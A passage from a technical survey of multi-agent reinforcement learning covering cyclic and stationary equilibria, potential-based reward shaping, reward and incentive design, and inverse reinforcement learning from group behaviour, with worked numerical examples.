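Player 2's action values don't change either. A learner that stores only action values therefore can't distinguish the games, however much data it has. Storing the value of each state as well would let it do so. Zinkevich and colleagues mention this as a possible solution, but they knew of no algorithm that used it.

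They propose a different kind of solution, a cyclic equilibrium. The players repeat a fixed sequence of policies, and nobody can gain by deviating at any point in the cycle. Value iteration, the standard method of working backwards through an MDP, finds such cycles in games like this one. If it starts from values of zero in the token game, it settles into a cycle of five steps:

| Step | Player 1, if it has the token | Player 2, if it has the token |
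|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | sends |
| 2 | sends | sends |
| 3 | sends | keeps |
| 4 | keeps | keeps |
| 5 | keeps | keeps |

No player randomises, but the players need a shared clock. At every step, a player that has the token expects more than the 4 it would get in the stationary equilibrium. Player 1 expects between 5.2 and 6.8, and player 2 expects between 4.3 and 4.7.

Cycles also appeared in games that Zinkevich and colleagues generated at random. In 26% of the games with ten states, three actions and both players acting at once, none of the eight versions of value iteration they tried converged to a stationary equilibrium. One version found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time, although these cycles may require a referee to recommend actions.

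### How hard is it to find a stationary equilibrium?

An algorithm can find an optimal stationary policy for an MDP in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find, and few researchers expect polynomial-time algorithms for the hardest of them. The result holds even with two players who take turns and a discount factor of ½. It applies to equilibria that hold from every starting state, approximated to a fixed accuracy.

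The proof turns a circuit into a game. Each value in the circuit becomes the probability that a player chooses a certain action in a certain state, and the rewards force these probabilities to satisfy the constraints set by the circuit's gates. The token game works similarly on a small scale, since player 1's rewards determine how often player 2 sends.

Finding an equilibrium can remain hard even under a weaker definition of equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random, and no player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator. A linear program can find such an equilibrium efficiently when the game has one state. But when players take turns, only one acts at a time, so the mediator has nothing to correlate, and finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a stationary Nash equilibrium.

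That argument depends on control passing from player to player. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains PPAD-complete when one player controls all the transitions, even with two players and two actions each. It becomes easy if, in addition, only the other player affects the rewards.

The difficulty comes from requiring the mediator to use the same rule whenever a state recurs. If the rule may also depend on the time step, an algorithm can start at a distant final step and work backwards, solving one linear program for each state and step. Because later rewards are discounted, about $\ln(1/\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps are enough, or 46 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns such an equilibrium from a polynomial amount of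 experience.

When several agents act at once, they need the mediator, or a shared source of random numbers, while they run. If they have to choose independently, they need a Nash equilibrium. Finding one is PPAD-hard even with two players and a single state, so letting policies depend on the time step doesn't make it easy.

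## Does reward shaping stay harmless with several agents?

Agents that can't compute an equilibrium have to find one by learning, and learning is slow when rewards are rare. A common remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps, such as moving closer to a goal. The designer means the added rewards only as guidance, but the agents maximise them along with the original ones. One form of shaping never changes which policies are optimal for a single agent. With several agents, it preserves the set of equilibria but can change which equilibrium they learn.

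### The single-agent theorem

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show how shaping can go wrong. In one example, a bicycle rides along a line of four positions towards a goal. Each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back now earn 1 in total, so the bicycle maximises its total reward by going back and forth forever. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point.

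Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard solution. The designer chooses a shaping potential $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state, and adds this reward to each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the bicycle's four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses 3:

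| | Step forward | Step back | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| With a bonus of 3 for steps forward | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| With the shaping potential | 2 | −4 | −2 |

The same cancellation happens over any run. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

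Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't influence, so every policy's value from that state changes by the same amount and the optimal policies stay the same. If a run ends after $T$ steps, a term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ is also left over, so the designer should set the potential of every end state to zero.

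For example, suppose an agent can go from the start to the end directly or through a middle state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and potentials of 2, 5 and 0 for start, middle and end, the direct route adds $0 - 2 = -2$. The detour adds $0.9 \times 5 - 2 = 2.5$ on the first step and $0 - 5 = -5$ on the second. After discounting the second step, the detour's total is $2.5 - 0.9 \times 5 = -2$, the same as the direct route's.

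Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form can make a suboptimal policy look optimal in some environment. Suppose the direct route originally earned a reward of 1.5 and the detour earned nothing. If the designer adds a reward of 3 for reaching the middle state, the agent now prefers the detour.

### The same cancellation in a Markov game

In a Markov game, each agent $i$ can have its own shaping potential $\Phi_i$. The derivation uses only the sequence of states, so it doesn't matter how many agents produced that sequence. For every joint policy $\pi$, whether or not it is an equilibrium, agent $i$'s shaped value is

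$$\tilde V_i^{\pi}(s) = V_i^{\pi}(s) - \Phi_i(s)$$

If agent $i$ changes its policy while the others keep theirs, $\Phi_i(s)$ cancels:

$$\tilde V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s) - \tilde V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}(s) = V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s) - V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}(s)$$

Potential-based shaping leaves every agent's best responses unchanged, so the game keeps the same Nash equilibria. The designer can shape only some agents or give each a different potential, but each shaping reward must use its agent's discount factor. A Markov potential game also keeps its game potential, because that function measures only what agents gain by changing policy. Difference rewards similarly preserve these gains by subtracting a term the agent can't influence.

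Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved both halves of the theorem:

- **Sufficiency:** if every agent's added reward comes from a shaping potential, the shaped and original games have the same Nash equilibria.
- **Necessity:** if the added rewards don't have this form, there are transitions and original rewards for which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original.

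Their counterexample for the second half has the same structure as the direct route and the detour. One player chooses the route and the others' actions have no effect, so the game contains the single-agent problem. This shows that a designer who knows nothing about the game can rely only on potential-based bonuses, though other bonuses may be harmless in some games.

### Which equilibrium do the agents learn?

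With one agent, shaping is harmless if it preserves the optimal policies, because they all have the same value. Equilibria among several agents can differ in value, so shaping can preserve the set of equilibria and still lead the agents to a worse one.

Suppose two robots first choose a crate to go to and then try to lift it. The large crate earns a shared reward of 10 and the small one 6, but either takes two robots to lift. If the robots go to different crates, they earn 0. Both "large, large" and "small, small" are equilibria. The designer now gives a potential of 8 to the state in which both robots are at the small crate and 0 to every other state. With no discounting, the rewards are:

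| Crates chosen | Original reward on arrival, then on lifting | Shaped reward on arrival, then on lifting | Total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 0, then 10 | 0, then 10 | 10 |
| Small, small | 0, then 6 | 8, then −2 | 6 |
| Different | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0 |

A robot that knew all these numbers would make the same choice with or without shaping. Against a partner that picks a crate by coin toss, the large crate is worth 5 and the small one 3 in both cases. A Q-learner, however, receives the 8 immediately and credits it to its choice of crate, but needs more visits to connect that choice with the reward for lifting, so the small crate looks better early on. If both robots start to favour the small crate, they will eventually learn that it earns only 6. By then, a robot that switches to the large crate alone earns 0, so both keep choosing the small one.

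Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for a single agent, shaping a Q-learner affects its behaviour in the same way as starting its value estimates at the shaping potential. Shaping gives the agent initial beliefs, which experience then corrects. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended this result to several independent learners in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. In a group, one agent's initial beliefs also affect what the others experience, and the group's behaviour may settle before experience corrects those beliefs.

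Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a game where agent 1 first chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a coordination step. At that step, two agents that choose the same action earn 10, and two that choose differently earn −10. Choosing differently is not an equilibrium, since agent 1 could take the safe option instead. They trained pairs of Q-learners 100 times with each kind of added reward:

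| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 10 in 72% of runs, otherwise the safe 9 |
| Potential highest where the actions match | 10 in every run |
| Potential highest where the actions differ | The safe 9 |
| Fixed bonuses, with 30 for different actions | Different actions |

As the theorem predicts, the misleading potential never made the agents settle on different actions. The fixed bonuses did, because choosing differently now earned $-10 + 30 = 20$. But the misleading potential kept the agents from the best equilibrium. They also settled after about 10,000 rounds, compared with 29,000 for unshaped agents, so quick convergence doesn't show that a potential is good. The loss was only one point here, but it could be much larger in a game with a worse safe option.

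For a single agent, the ideal shaping potential is the optimal value function, because the agent then needs to look only one step ahead. For several agents, Lu and colleagues suggest using an approximation of each agent's equilibrium value as its potential. If there are several equilibria, however, the designer must first choose one. In the crate example, the two equilibria have values of 10 and 6 from the start, and a potential built from the equilibrium with value 6 would guide the robots towards the small crate.

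### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise a potential as the agents learn, or have a program do so. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this preserves the equilibria too, as long as each state's potential is the one it had when the agent arrived there:

$$F(s, t, s', t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are the times of arrival in $s$ and $s'$. Suppose that, with no discounting, an agent enters a state with a potential of 10, and the designer lowers that potential to 2 before the agent leaves. The shaping reward for leaving must still subtract 10. If it subtracted only 2, the agent would gain 8 by passing through the state, and the terms would no longer cancel.

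The potential never has to converge. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in the coordination game, with the safe option lowered to 5, by drawing new random potentials for each agent at every step. In one version, the random potentials were much higher where the agents' actions differed. The agents still ended only in the original equilibria. Because the random rewards changed how they explored, they reached the best equilibrium more often than unshaped agents, which reached it in less than 10% of cases. Random potentials are not a good method in general, though. In a single-agent maze, they slowed learning, but the agent still found the shortest route.

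*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses changing potentials in teams of two to four simulated robots. A model that can interpret images compares the robots' camera views in pairs and estimates which robot is contributing more. The method turns these comparisons into a score for each robot, which serves as its shaping potential. The teams succeeded in more than 47% of attempts at each of three tasks, while no baseline reached 50% on any of them. The best models' comparisons were right a little over 70% of the time. Because the scores enter as potentials, wrong comparisons can misdirect exploration but can't create new equilibria.

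The cancellation also means that a robot with consistently high scores receives nothing extra over the whole run. Shaping can give an agent its reward earlier, but can't give it a larger total in runs where it contributed more, which matters for methods that divide up a team's reward. In *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024) spread a reward that arrives at the end of a run over the earlier steps and the agents. They argue that a class of such divisions is equivalent to potential-based shaping. The guarantee applies only if each agent's total is a fixed positive fraction of the team's total, plus a constant, so a division that gives an agent a larger fraction for better work needs a different justification.

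### Learning a reward that keeps the order

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the original reward with a learned one instead of adding to it. The method alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents train on the learned reward and record their behaviour. In the second, the method takes pairs of recorded segments and adjusts the learned reward so that the segment with the higher original reward also has the higher learned total. The learned reward can then arrive at every step, even if the original arrives rarely.

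Abboud and Gal justify this with a theorem. If, for any fixed policies of the other agents, an agent's old and new rewards rank all its possible runs in the same order, the agent has the same best responses under both. If this is true of every agent, the Nash equilibria are the same.

The theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic, and its proof also treats the other agents' actions as deterministic. When chance affects the outcome, a new reward can rank the runs in the same order and still change which action is best. Suppose an agent's three possible runs earn 0, 4 and 10 under the original reward, and 0, 6 and 10 under a new one. One action always leads to the middle run. The other leads to the best or the worst run, depending on a teammate's coin toss, so it averages 5 under both rewards. The second action is better under the original reward (5 against 4), but the first is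 better under the new one (6 against 5). The proof therefore doesn't cover equilibria in which agents randomise, whereas potential-based shaping preserves those as well.

In practice, the learned reward also matches the order only approximately. In Abboud and Gal's experiments, it scored 16-step segments when the original reward arrived only every 20 steps, so some segments contained no original reward.

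The experiments used agents that find their way across a grid to a series of destinations without colliding. Each agent earns 0.01 whenever it moves onto a waypoint along its planned route, but receives these rewards in batches. The cumulative reward at the end of training, averaged over ten runs with one of the two learning methods, was:

| Agents | No shaping | Potential based on distance | ARMS |
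|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

These scores are misleading because the ARMS agents hardly ever reached a destination. The team of 16 averaged about one arrival every 500 steps. Its members had learned to move back and forth, collecting the waypoint reward half the time. When Abboud and Gal made the agents explore more, arrivals rose to about one every 32 steps. On new maps, teams of 32 trained this way averaged 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 6.6 for the distance potential and 7.8 without shaping. Abboud and Gal give arrival rates only for ARMS, so it isn't clear how much better ARMS is at getting agents to their destinations.

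The waypoint reward has the same flaw as the bicycle's bonus, because it adds reward when an agent moves onto a waypoint but subtracts none when the agent moves off. Neither adding a shaping potential nor switching to an order-preserving reward would remove this flaw, because both preserve whatever behaviour the original reward favours.

### When only the cook gets the bonus

Many designers use fixed bonuses for useful events, but these bonuses have no such guarantee. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) studies them in Overcooked, a cooking game for two chefs. In one kitchen, a counter separates the chefs. One has the onions and dishes and must pass them across to the other, who has the pots. Delivering a soup with three onions earns 20, which the chefs share equally, and any other soup earns nothing. The game's built-in bonuses are 3 for putting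 an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish when one is useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Each bonus goes only to the chef who acts.

Chefs trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, and not one was valid. Most contained a single onion. The bonuses could have this effect because they don't come from a shaping potential. When the cook puts one onion in the pot, cooks it and removes the soup, the pot is empty again, but the cook has earned $3 + 5 = 8$. With a shaping potential and no discounting, a cycle that returns the kitchen to its earlier state would add zero. (With discounting, repeating the cycle for ever would add no more than standing still.)

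Who received the bonuses mattered as much as their size. Urgun and Gungor trained chefs on the same bonuses but split each one equally between the two. They also had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write and revise reward programs, helped by measurements of which actions each program favoured. The best program gave part of the credit for each onion in the pot to the supplier. In a control version, the cook received all of it, and the team's total stayed the same. The average scores over five training runs were:

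| Reward | Supplier shares the credit | Only the acting chef gets it | Drop (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 65.6 | 0.4 | 65.2 (40.9 to 91.6) |
| Language model's program | 68.1 | 0.4 | 67.7 (52.5 to 83.6) |

In the control version of the language model's program, the number of useful onions put into the pot fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode because the supplier mostly stopped providing them. The effect depends on each chef learning from its own reward, since moving credit between the chefs would change nothing if both learned from the team's total.

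The language model's revisions suggest the same cause. Penalising invalid soups stopped the exploit, but the chefs then delivered nothing. When the model also shared the credit for onions, the score in a development run rose to 110.7. In new training runs, its final program scored 87.2 and the equally shared bonuses scored 65.6, but this gap was within the variation between runs.

The equally shared bonuses were not potential-based either, yet they produced cooperation, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't by itself explain the collapse. In every version the supplier received half the reward for each valid delivery, so it had a reason to help. It probably experienced too few deliveries to learn that helping led to reward.

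A designer could remove the exploit by giving both chefs a shaping potential of 3 for each onion in the pot. Each chef would gain 9 as three onions went in and lose 9 when the soup came out. The gain and loss would also cancel for a soup with one onion. Giving this potential only to the cook would also preserve the equilibria, but the supplier would then have to learn from deliveries alone, and chefs trained without any bonuses scored 0.

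## Which rewards make a chosen joint behaviour stable?

Potential-based shaping leaves a game's equilibria unchanged, so a designer who wants a different joint policy has to solve the inverse problem of finding rewards that lead the agents to it. Garrido-Merchán notes that reward design for a single agent is a small case of mechanism design, in which a designer fixes the outcome and solves for the rules. With several agents, the rules lead to an equilibrium instead of an optimum.

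### One agent

Skalse and Abate noted that a deterministic policy is optimal if the agent receives a reward of 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. It is also the only optimal policy, because the agent receives 0 instead of 1 whenever it takes a different action.

No reward can make a randomised policy the only optimal one. The policy's value in a state is an average over the actions it uses there, so it can be optimal only if those actions are all equally good. A deterministic policy that picks one of those actions in each state is then optimal too.

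### Deterministic joint policies

The result for deterministic policies also holds for groups. If each agent earns 1 for taking its prescribed action in the current state and 0 otherwise, taking that action is its only best response, whatever the others do. The prescribed joint policy is then the only equilibrium, and the agents don't have to predict one another. The example in which robot 1 was rewarded for going left and robot 2 for going right used rewards of this kind.

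In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a designer who can only use rewards from a fixed list, such as grades from A to F. Two different values are enough to make each agent's part in the chosen joint behaviour strictly best for that agent, whatever the others do. If a two-player game must remain zero-sum, the designer needs three values. Player 1's reward must fall if player 1 alone deviates from the chosen behaviour, and it must rise if player 2 alone deviates, because player 2 has to lose by deviating. Player 1's reward for the chosen behaviour must therefore lie between two other values.

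Usually a game already exists, and the designer wants to change it as little as possible. The two robots from the earlier example earn 10 for lifting the large crate together, 6 for lifting the small one together and nothing if they separate. The designer can promise a reward of 7 to a robot that goes to the large crate alone. Going there then earns a robot 10 rather than 0 if its partner does the same, and 7 rather than 6 if its partner goes to the small crate, so "large, large" becomes the only equilibrium. At that equilibrium neither robot is ever alone, so the designer never has to give the promised reward. Robots that learn by trial and error would still collect it sometimes while they explore.

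### Randomised joint policies

A designer may also want agents to randomise, for example so that an intruder can't predict which door a guard will check. A randomised joint policy can be a game's only equilibrium. In matching pennies, each player is indifferent between heads and tails only while the other tosses a fair coin. If either player favours one side, the other has a single best reply, which gives the first player a reason to switch, so no other pair of strategies is stable.

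A shared reward can't make a randomised joint policy the only equilibrium, because some deterministic joint policy always maximises the shared reward and is therefore also an equilibrium. The same is true of every Markov potential game, because it always has a deterministic equilibrium.

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, solve the problem for two-player zero-sum games with a fixed number of steps. The designer chooses a target policy for each player and a range for the game's value, then looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target the only equilibrium and puts the value in that range. They require a single equilibrium because the designer doesn't control how the players search for one, and this way any method that finds an equilibrium finds the target.

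Take a single decision first. Let $R$ be the table of player 1's rewards, which are player 2's losses. Player 1 should choose its actions with probabilities $p$, using only those in a set $I$, and player 2 with probabilities $q$, using only those in $J$. If the game's value is $v$, the target must satisfy

$$(Rq)_i = v \ \text{ for } i \in I, \qquad (Rq)_i < v \ \text{ for } i \notin I$$

$$(p^\top R)_j = v \ \text{ for } j \in J, \qquad (p^\top R)_j > v \ \text{ for } j \notin J$$

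Each player is indifferent among the actions it is supposed to use, and does strictly worse with any other. This makes the target an equilibrium but doesn't make it unique. A game in which every reward is zero leaves both players indifferent under any policies at all. Wu and colleagues therefore add the condition that this matrix is invertible, where $R_{IJ}$ is the part of the table that the target uses:

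$$\begin{bmatrix} R_{IJ} & -\mathbf{1} \\ \mathbf{1}^\top & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Invertibility means that the equalities have only one solution. Together, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for uniqueness.

An invertible matrix is square, so both players must use the same number of actions. Suppose instead that a guard randomises over three doors and an intruder over two. The guard's three probabilities and the game's value are four unknowns, but there are only three equations, two from the intruder's indifference and one from the probabilities adding up to 1. The guard can therefore shift its probabilities slightly while keeping the intruder indifferent, and each shift gives another equilibrium.

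Equal numbers of actions are also sufficient, as long as the designer accepts a value strictly inside the allowed range of rewards. Wu and colleagues prove this by constructing a suitable game, an extended form of rock, paper, scissors. Number the $k$ actions that each player should use from 0 to $k-1$. In row $i$, the construction puts

$$-\frac{c}{p_i q_{i+1}} \text{ in column } i+1, \qquad \frac{c}{p_i q_{i+2}} \text{ in column } i+2$$

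and zero in the other used columns, counting past the last column back to the first. The constant $c$ keeps every entry between −1 and 1. When player 2 follows $q$, the two entries contribute $-c/p_i$ and $c/p_i$, which cancel, so every row is worth 0. The columns cancel in the same way. A player that takes an unused action loses 1 if the other keeps to the used ones. (If the target is deterministic, only these penalties are needed.)

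For example, suppose the guard should check the left door with probability ⅔ and the intruder should try each door half the time. With $c = 1/6$, the guard's rewards are:

| | Intruder goes left | Intruder goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard goes left** | ½ | −½ |
| **Guard goes right** | −1 | 1 |

The stakes are twice as high when the guard goes right, so the guard must go right half as often as left to keep the intruder indifferent. When all actions are equally likely, the construction gives matching pennies for two actions and ordinary rock, paper, scissors for three.

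The constructed game may look nothing like the original, so Wu and colleagues use it only for a finishing touch. Their algorithm, Relax and Perturb, has two steps:

1. Drop the invertibility condition, replace each strict inequality with a small margin, and find the cheapest rewards that satisfy what is left. The constraints are linear, so standard solvers are fast.
2. Add a tiny random multiple of the extended rock, paper, scissors game. This preserves the players' indifference and makes the matrix invertible with probability 1.

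As the margins shrink, the cost approaches the lowest possible. On a laptop, the algorithm modified games with 512 actions per player in about 10 seconds. One test used a five-action version of rock, paper, scissors, in which the players should choose three actions with probability 1/9 each and two with probability 1/3 each. Changing one pair of rewards from ±1 to ±3 made choosing all five actions with equal probability the only equilibrium, and this is easier for people to play.

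In a Markov game, the same conditions apply to the table of action values in each state at each step. These values include later rewards, so a designer can work backwards from the last step. In every state and at every step, the target must use the same number of actions for both players.

An attacker who can alter rewards could use the same method to install a joint policy that favours one player. Wu and colleagues point out that a randomised target would arouse less suspicion, since most games have randomised equilibria. Han and colleagues add that an attacker who uses only ordinary reward values is harder to detect, and they suggest that defenders check for small changes to the rewards.

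### Adding payments to an existing game

Sometimes a designer can't rewrite the agents' rewards but can add payments or charges. The server from the discussion of individual rewards shows how. Two agents each earned $x_i(12 - x_1 - x_2)$ and sent 4 units of work each, although 3 each would have been better for the pair. Suppose the designer charges a toll $\tau$ per unit. Agent 1's best response now satisfies

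$$12 - 2x_1 - x_2 - \tau = 0$$

and agent 2's has the same form. With $\tau = 3$, the only equilibrium is 3 units each. The right toll equals the other agent's load, because each extra unit from agent 1 slows all of agent 2's work by 1. For $n$ agents it is $6(n-1)/n$, which is zero for a lone agent. The designer can return the revenue in equal fixed payments, which don't affect what the agents choose.

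Some missions need payments that depend on the past. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) describes equilibrium design, in which a designer adds payments through a reward machine, an automaton that tracks progress through a mission. Each agent tries to maximise its average reward per step over an infinite run. The designer has its own score, also averaged over the run, and subtracts its payments from that score.

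In one example, a robot should carry goods from a depot to a delivery point through a left corridor, because the right corridor is under maintenance. The designer scores 1 when the robot uses the left corridor and 2 when it reaches the delivery point. The robot has no preferences, so in the worst case it moves between the depot and the right corridor forever, and the designer averages 0 per step. Paying the robot for every arrival at the delivery point would also reward trips through the right corridor. A reward machine can track the route and pay 1 only for arrivals through the left corridor. Each delivery takes three steps, so after the payment the designer averages $(1 + 2 - 1)/3 = 2/3$ per step.

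The designer does better by paying 1 only after every second delivery, which gives $(6 - 1)/6 = 5/6$. Paying after every $k$ deliveries gives

$$\frac{3k - 1}{3k}$$

This approaches 1 as $k$ grows, but the machine needs more states to count to a larger $k$, so no finite machine is the best one. Najib and Perelli conclude that the best payoff may require infinite memory, and their algorithm finds a payoff within a chosen distance of it. In this example, the payoff would only approach 1 even with infinite memory, because payments rare enough to average zero would give the robot no reason to deliver. The designer can pay so little because the robot has no delivery costs. If it did, the payments would have to cover them.

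With several agents, the designer must also decide which equilibrium to judge the payments by. Najib and Perelli call a change a weak improvement if it raises the designer's payoff at the best equilibrium, and a strong one if it raises the payoff at the worst. To find either, they treat the payments as the moves of an extra player. A reward machine is then a strategy for that player, and designing one means searching for equilibria in the enlarged game. Finding either kind of improvement is at least as hard as NP or coNP, but a polynomial-time algorithm could do it if it could call a solver for NP problems.

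### Learned incentives

To set the toll, the designer had to know how the agents' rewards depend on load. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) drops that assumption. The designer alternates between trial incentives, which reveal the agents' preferences, and the incentives that look best under its current estimate. For example, if agents weigh tolls by some unknown factor, the designer can learn that factor only by charging a toll and observing how the load changes. The paper also proves that, under a convexity condition, a linear charge on each agent's own action, like the toll, is enough to reach the social optimum. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) extends the approach to games that unfold over time, with random trials that fade as the estimates improve. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a leader makes side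 payments to several followers, each of which solves its own MDP. The leader weighs the change in their behaviour against what it pays.

*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) trains a neural network to design incentives for a whole family of games at once. The network takes a description of a game and outputs payments. A second network, trained beforehand and then frozen, predicts how the players will respond. The designer's loss depends on that prediction, so training can pass gradients back through the second network to improve the first.

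This requires an equilibrium that changes smoothly with the payments. Nash equilibria often don't, so Thoma and colleagues use correlated and coarse correlated equilibria instead. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by ignoring a mediator's recommendation, even after seeing it. For each type, they pick the most random approximate equilibrium, which is always unique.

They trained one designer network for each of three tasks, with two players and up to 16 actions each. In the first, an employer offers payments that depend on an outcome but can't see who did what. In the second, taxes should stop jobs from crowding onto the same machine. In the third, the network has to construct a game with a given equilibrium. They then replaced the predicted equilibrium with one from an exact solver:

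| Task and measure | Equilibrium | With predicted equilibrium | With exact equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: change in employer's payoff | correlated | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| | coarse correlated | +0.33 | +0.20 |
| Scheduling: change in busiest machine's finishing time | correlated | −0.339 | −0.096 |
| | coarse correlated | −0.211 | −0.050 |
| Target equilibrium: divergence from target | correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
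| | coarse correlated | 0.043 | 0.071 |

The incentives still helped on average, but much of the apparent gain disappeared. Under exact correlated equilibria, 48% of the contracts left the employer worse off than having no contract. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the designer network may be exploiting errors in the predictor, and propose retraining the predictor on the games the designer produces.

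### Recovering rewards from a group's behaviour

A designer can also start with a group that already behaves well and ask which rewards would explain its behaviour. For a single agent, this is inverse reinforcement learning. For a group, the natural answer is the feasible reward set, which contains every set of rewards that makes the observed joint policy $\pi^*$ an equilibrium:

$$V_i^{\pi^*}(s) \ge V_i^{(\pi_i,\, \pi^*_{-i})}(s) \quad \text{for every agent } i, \text{ policy } \pi_i \text{ and state } s$$

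The rewards that make a chosen joint behaviour stable always include constant rewards, which don't explain the behaviour because they make every joint policy an equilibrium. Adding potential-based shaping to any reward in this set gives another reward in the set. Both ambiguities also arise when inferring a single agent's reward from its behaviour.

With several agents, the observer also learns little about what happens when the others behave differently. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two hunters who each go after a stag or a hare. In the original game, each earns 3 if both hunt the stag, 1 if both hunt hares and nothing if they split up. An observer sees them always hunt the stag. This shows only that a hunter wouldn't gain by switching to hares alone, so the following games explain the observation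 equally well (each pair of numbers gives the rewards of hunters 1 and 2):

| | Both hunt stag | Only hunter 1 hunts stag | Only hunter 2 hunts stag | Both hunt hares | Deterministic equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | both stag, both hares |
| Alternative 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | both stag |
| Alternative 2 | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 | both stag, either hunter alone |

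If hunter 2 switches to hares, hunter 1 should switch too in the original game but stay with the stag in both alternatives. An agent trained on either alternative would fail with a new partner who hunts hares, even though it had matched the demonstration perfectly. Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring the rewards to explain all the original equilibria, but an observer rarely sees them all, and computing even one can be intractable.

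More data from the same equilibrium doesn't solve this problem, and estimating the equilibrium from samples adds another. Suppose an observer has never seen an agent take the left door. If the agent never takes it, the left door may be much worse than the right. But if the agent takes it with some tiny probability, say one in a billion, an exact equilibrium requires both doors to be equally good. No fixed amount of data can rule out the second case. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) proves that learning the feasible set can be impossible for this reason. Learning it becomes possible if every action an agent uses has some minimum probability, or if the observer asks only for rewards that make the behaviour an approximate equilibrium.

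When any rewards that explain the observed behaviour will do, finding them can be easy. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2024) uses two competing optimisers. One adjusts the rewards to make the behaviour stable, while the other looks for profitable deviations. For a large class of games, this finds suitable rewards in polynomial time, within a family the observer specifies in advance. Such rewards may still predict well. The approach forecast Spanish electricity prices better than ARIMA, a standard statistical method. *MA-UITD* (2026) likewise looks only for rewards compatible with the behaviour and doesn't claim to recover the true ones.

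### What randomness reveals

Agents that make occasional mistakes give away more about their rewards. Entropy regularisation models this by giving agents a bonus for randomising. In a single decision, let $\bar R_i(a)$ be the average reward that agent $i$ gets from action $a$, given how the others behave. Each agent then chooses $a$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\bar R_i(a)/\tau)$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how random the agent is. If all the agents behave this way at once, they are in a quantal response equilibrium. Taking logarithms gives

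$$\bar R_i(a) - \bar R_i(b) = \tau \ln \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\pi_i(b)}$$

How often an agent takes a worse action now shows how much worse it is. Suppose the two hunters have temperatures of 2 and 1. In the original game, they hunt the stag with probabilities 0.784 and 0.894. The observer knows the temperatures and knows that both hunters have the same rewards. Let $x$ be a hunter's gain from choosing the stag when its partner does, and $y$ its gain from choosing hares when its partner does. Then

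$$0.894\,x - 0.106\,y = 2 \ln \frac{0.784}{0.216} \approx 2.58$$

$$0.784\,x - 0.216\,y = \ln \frac{0.894}{0.106} \approx 2.13$$

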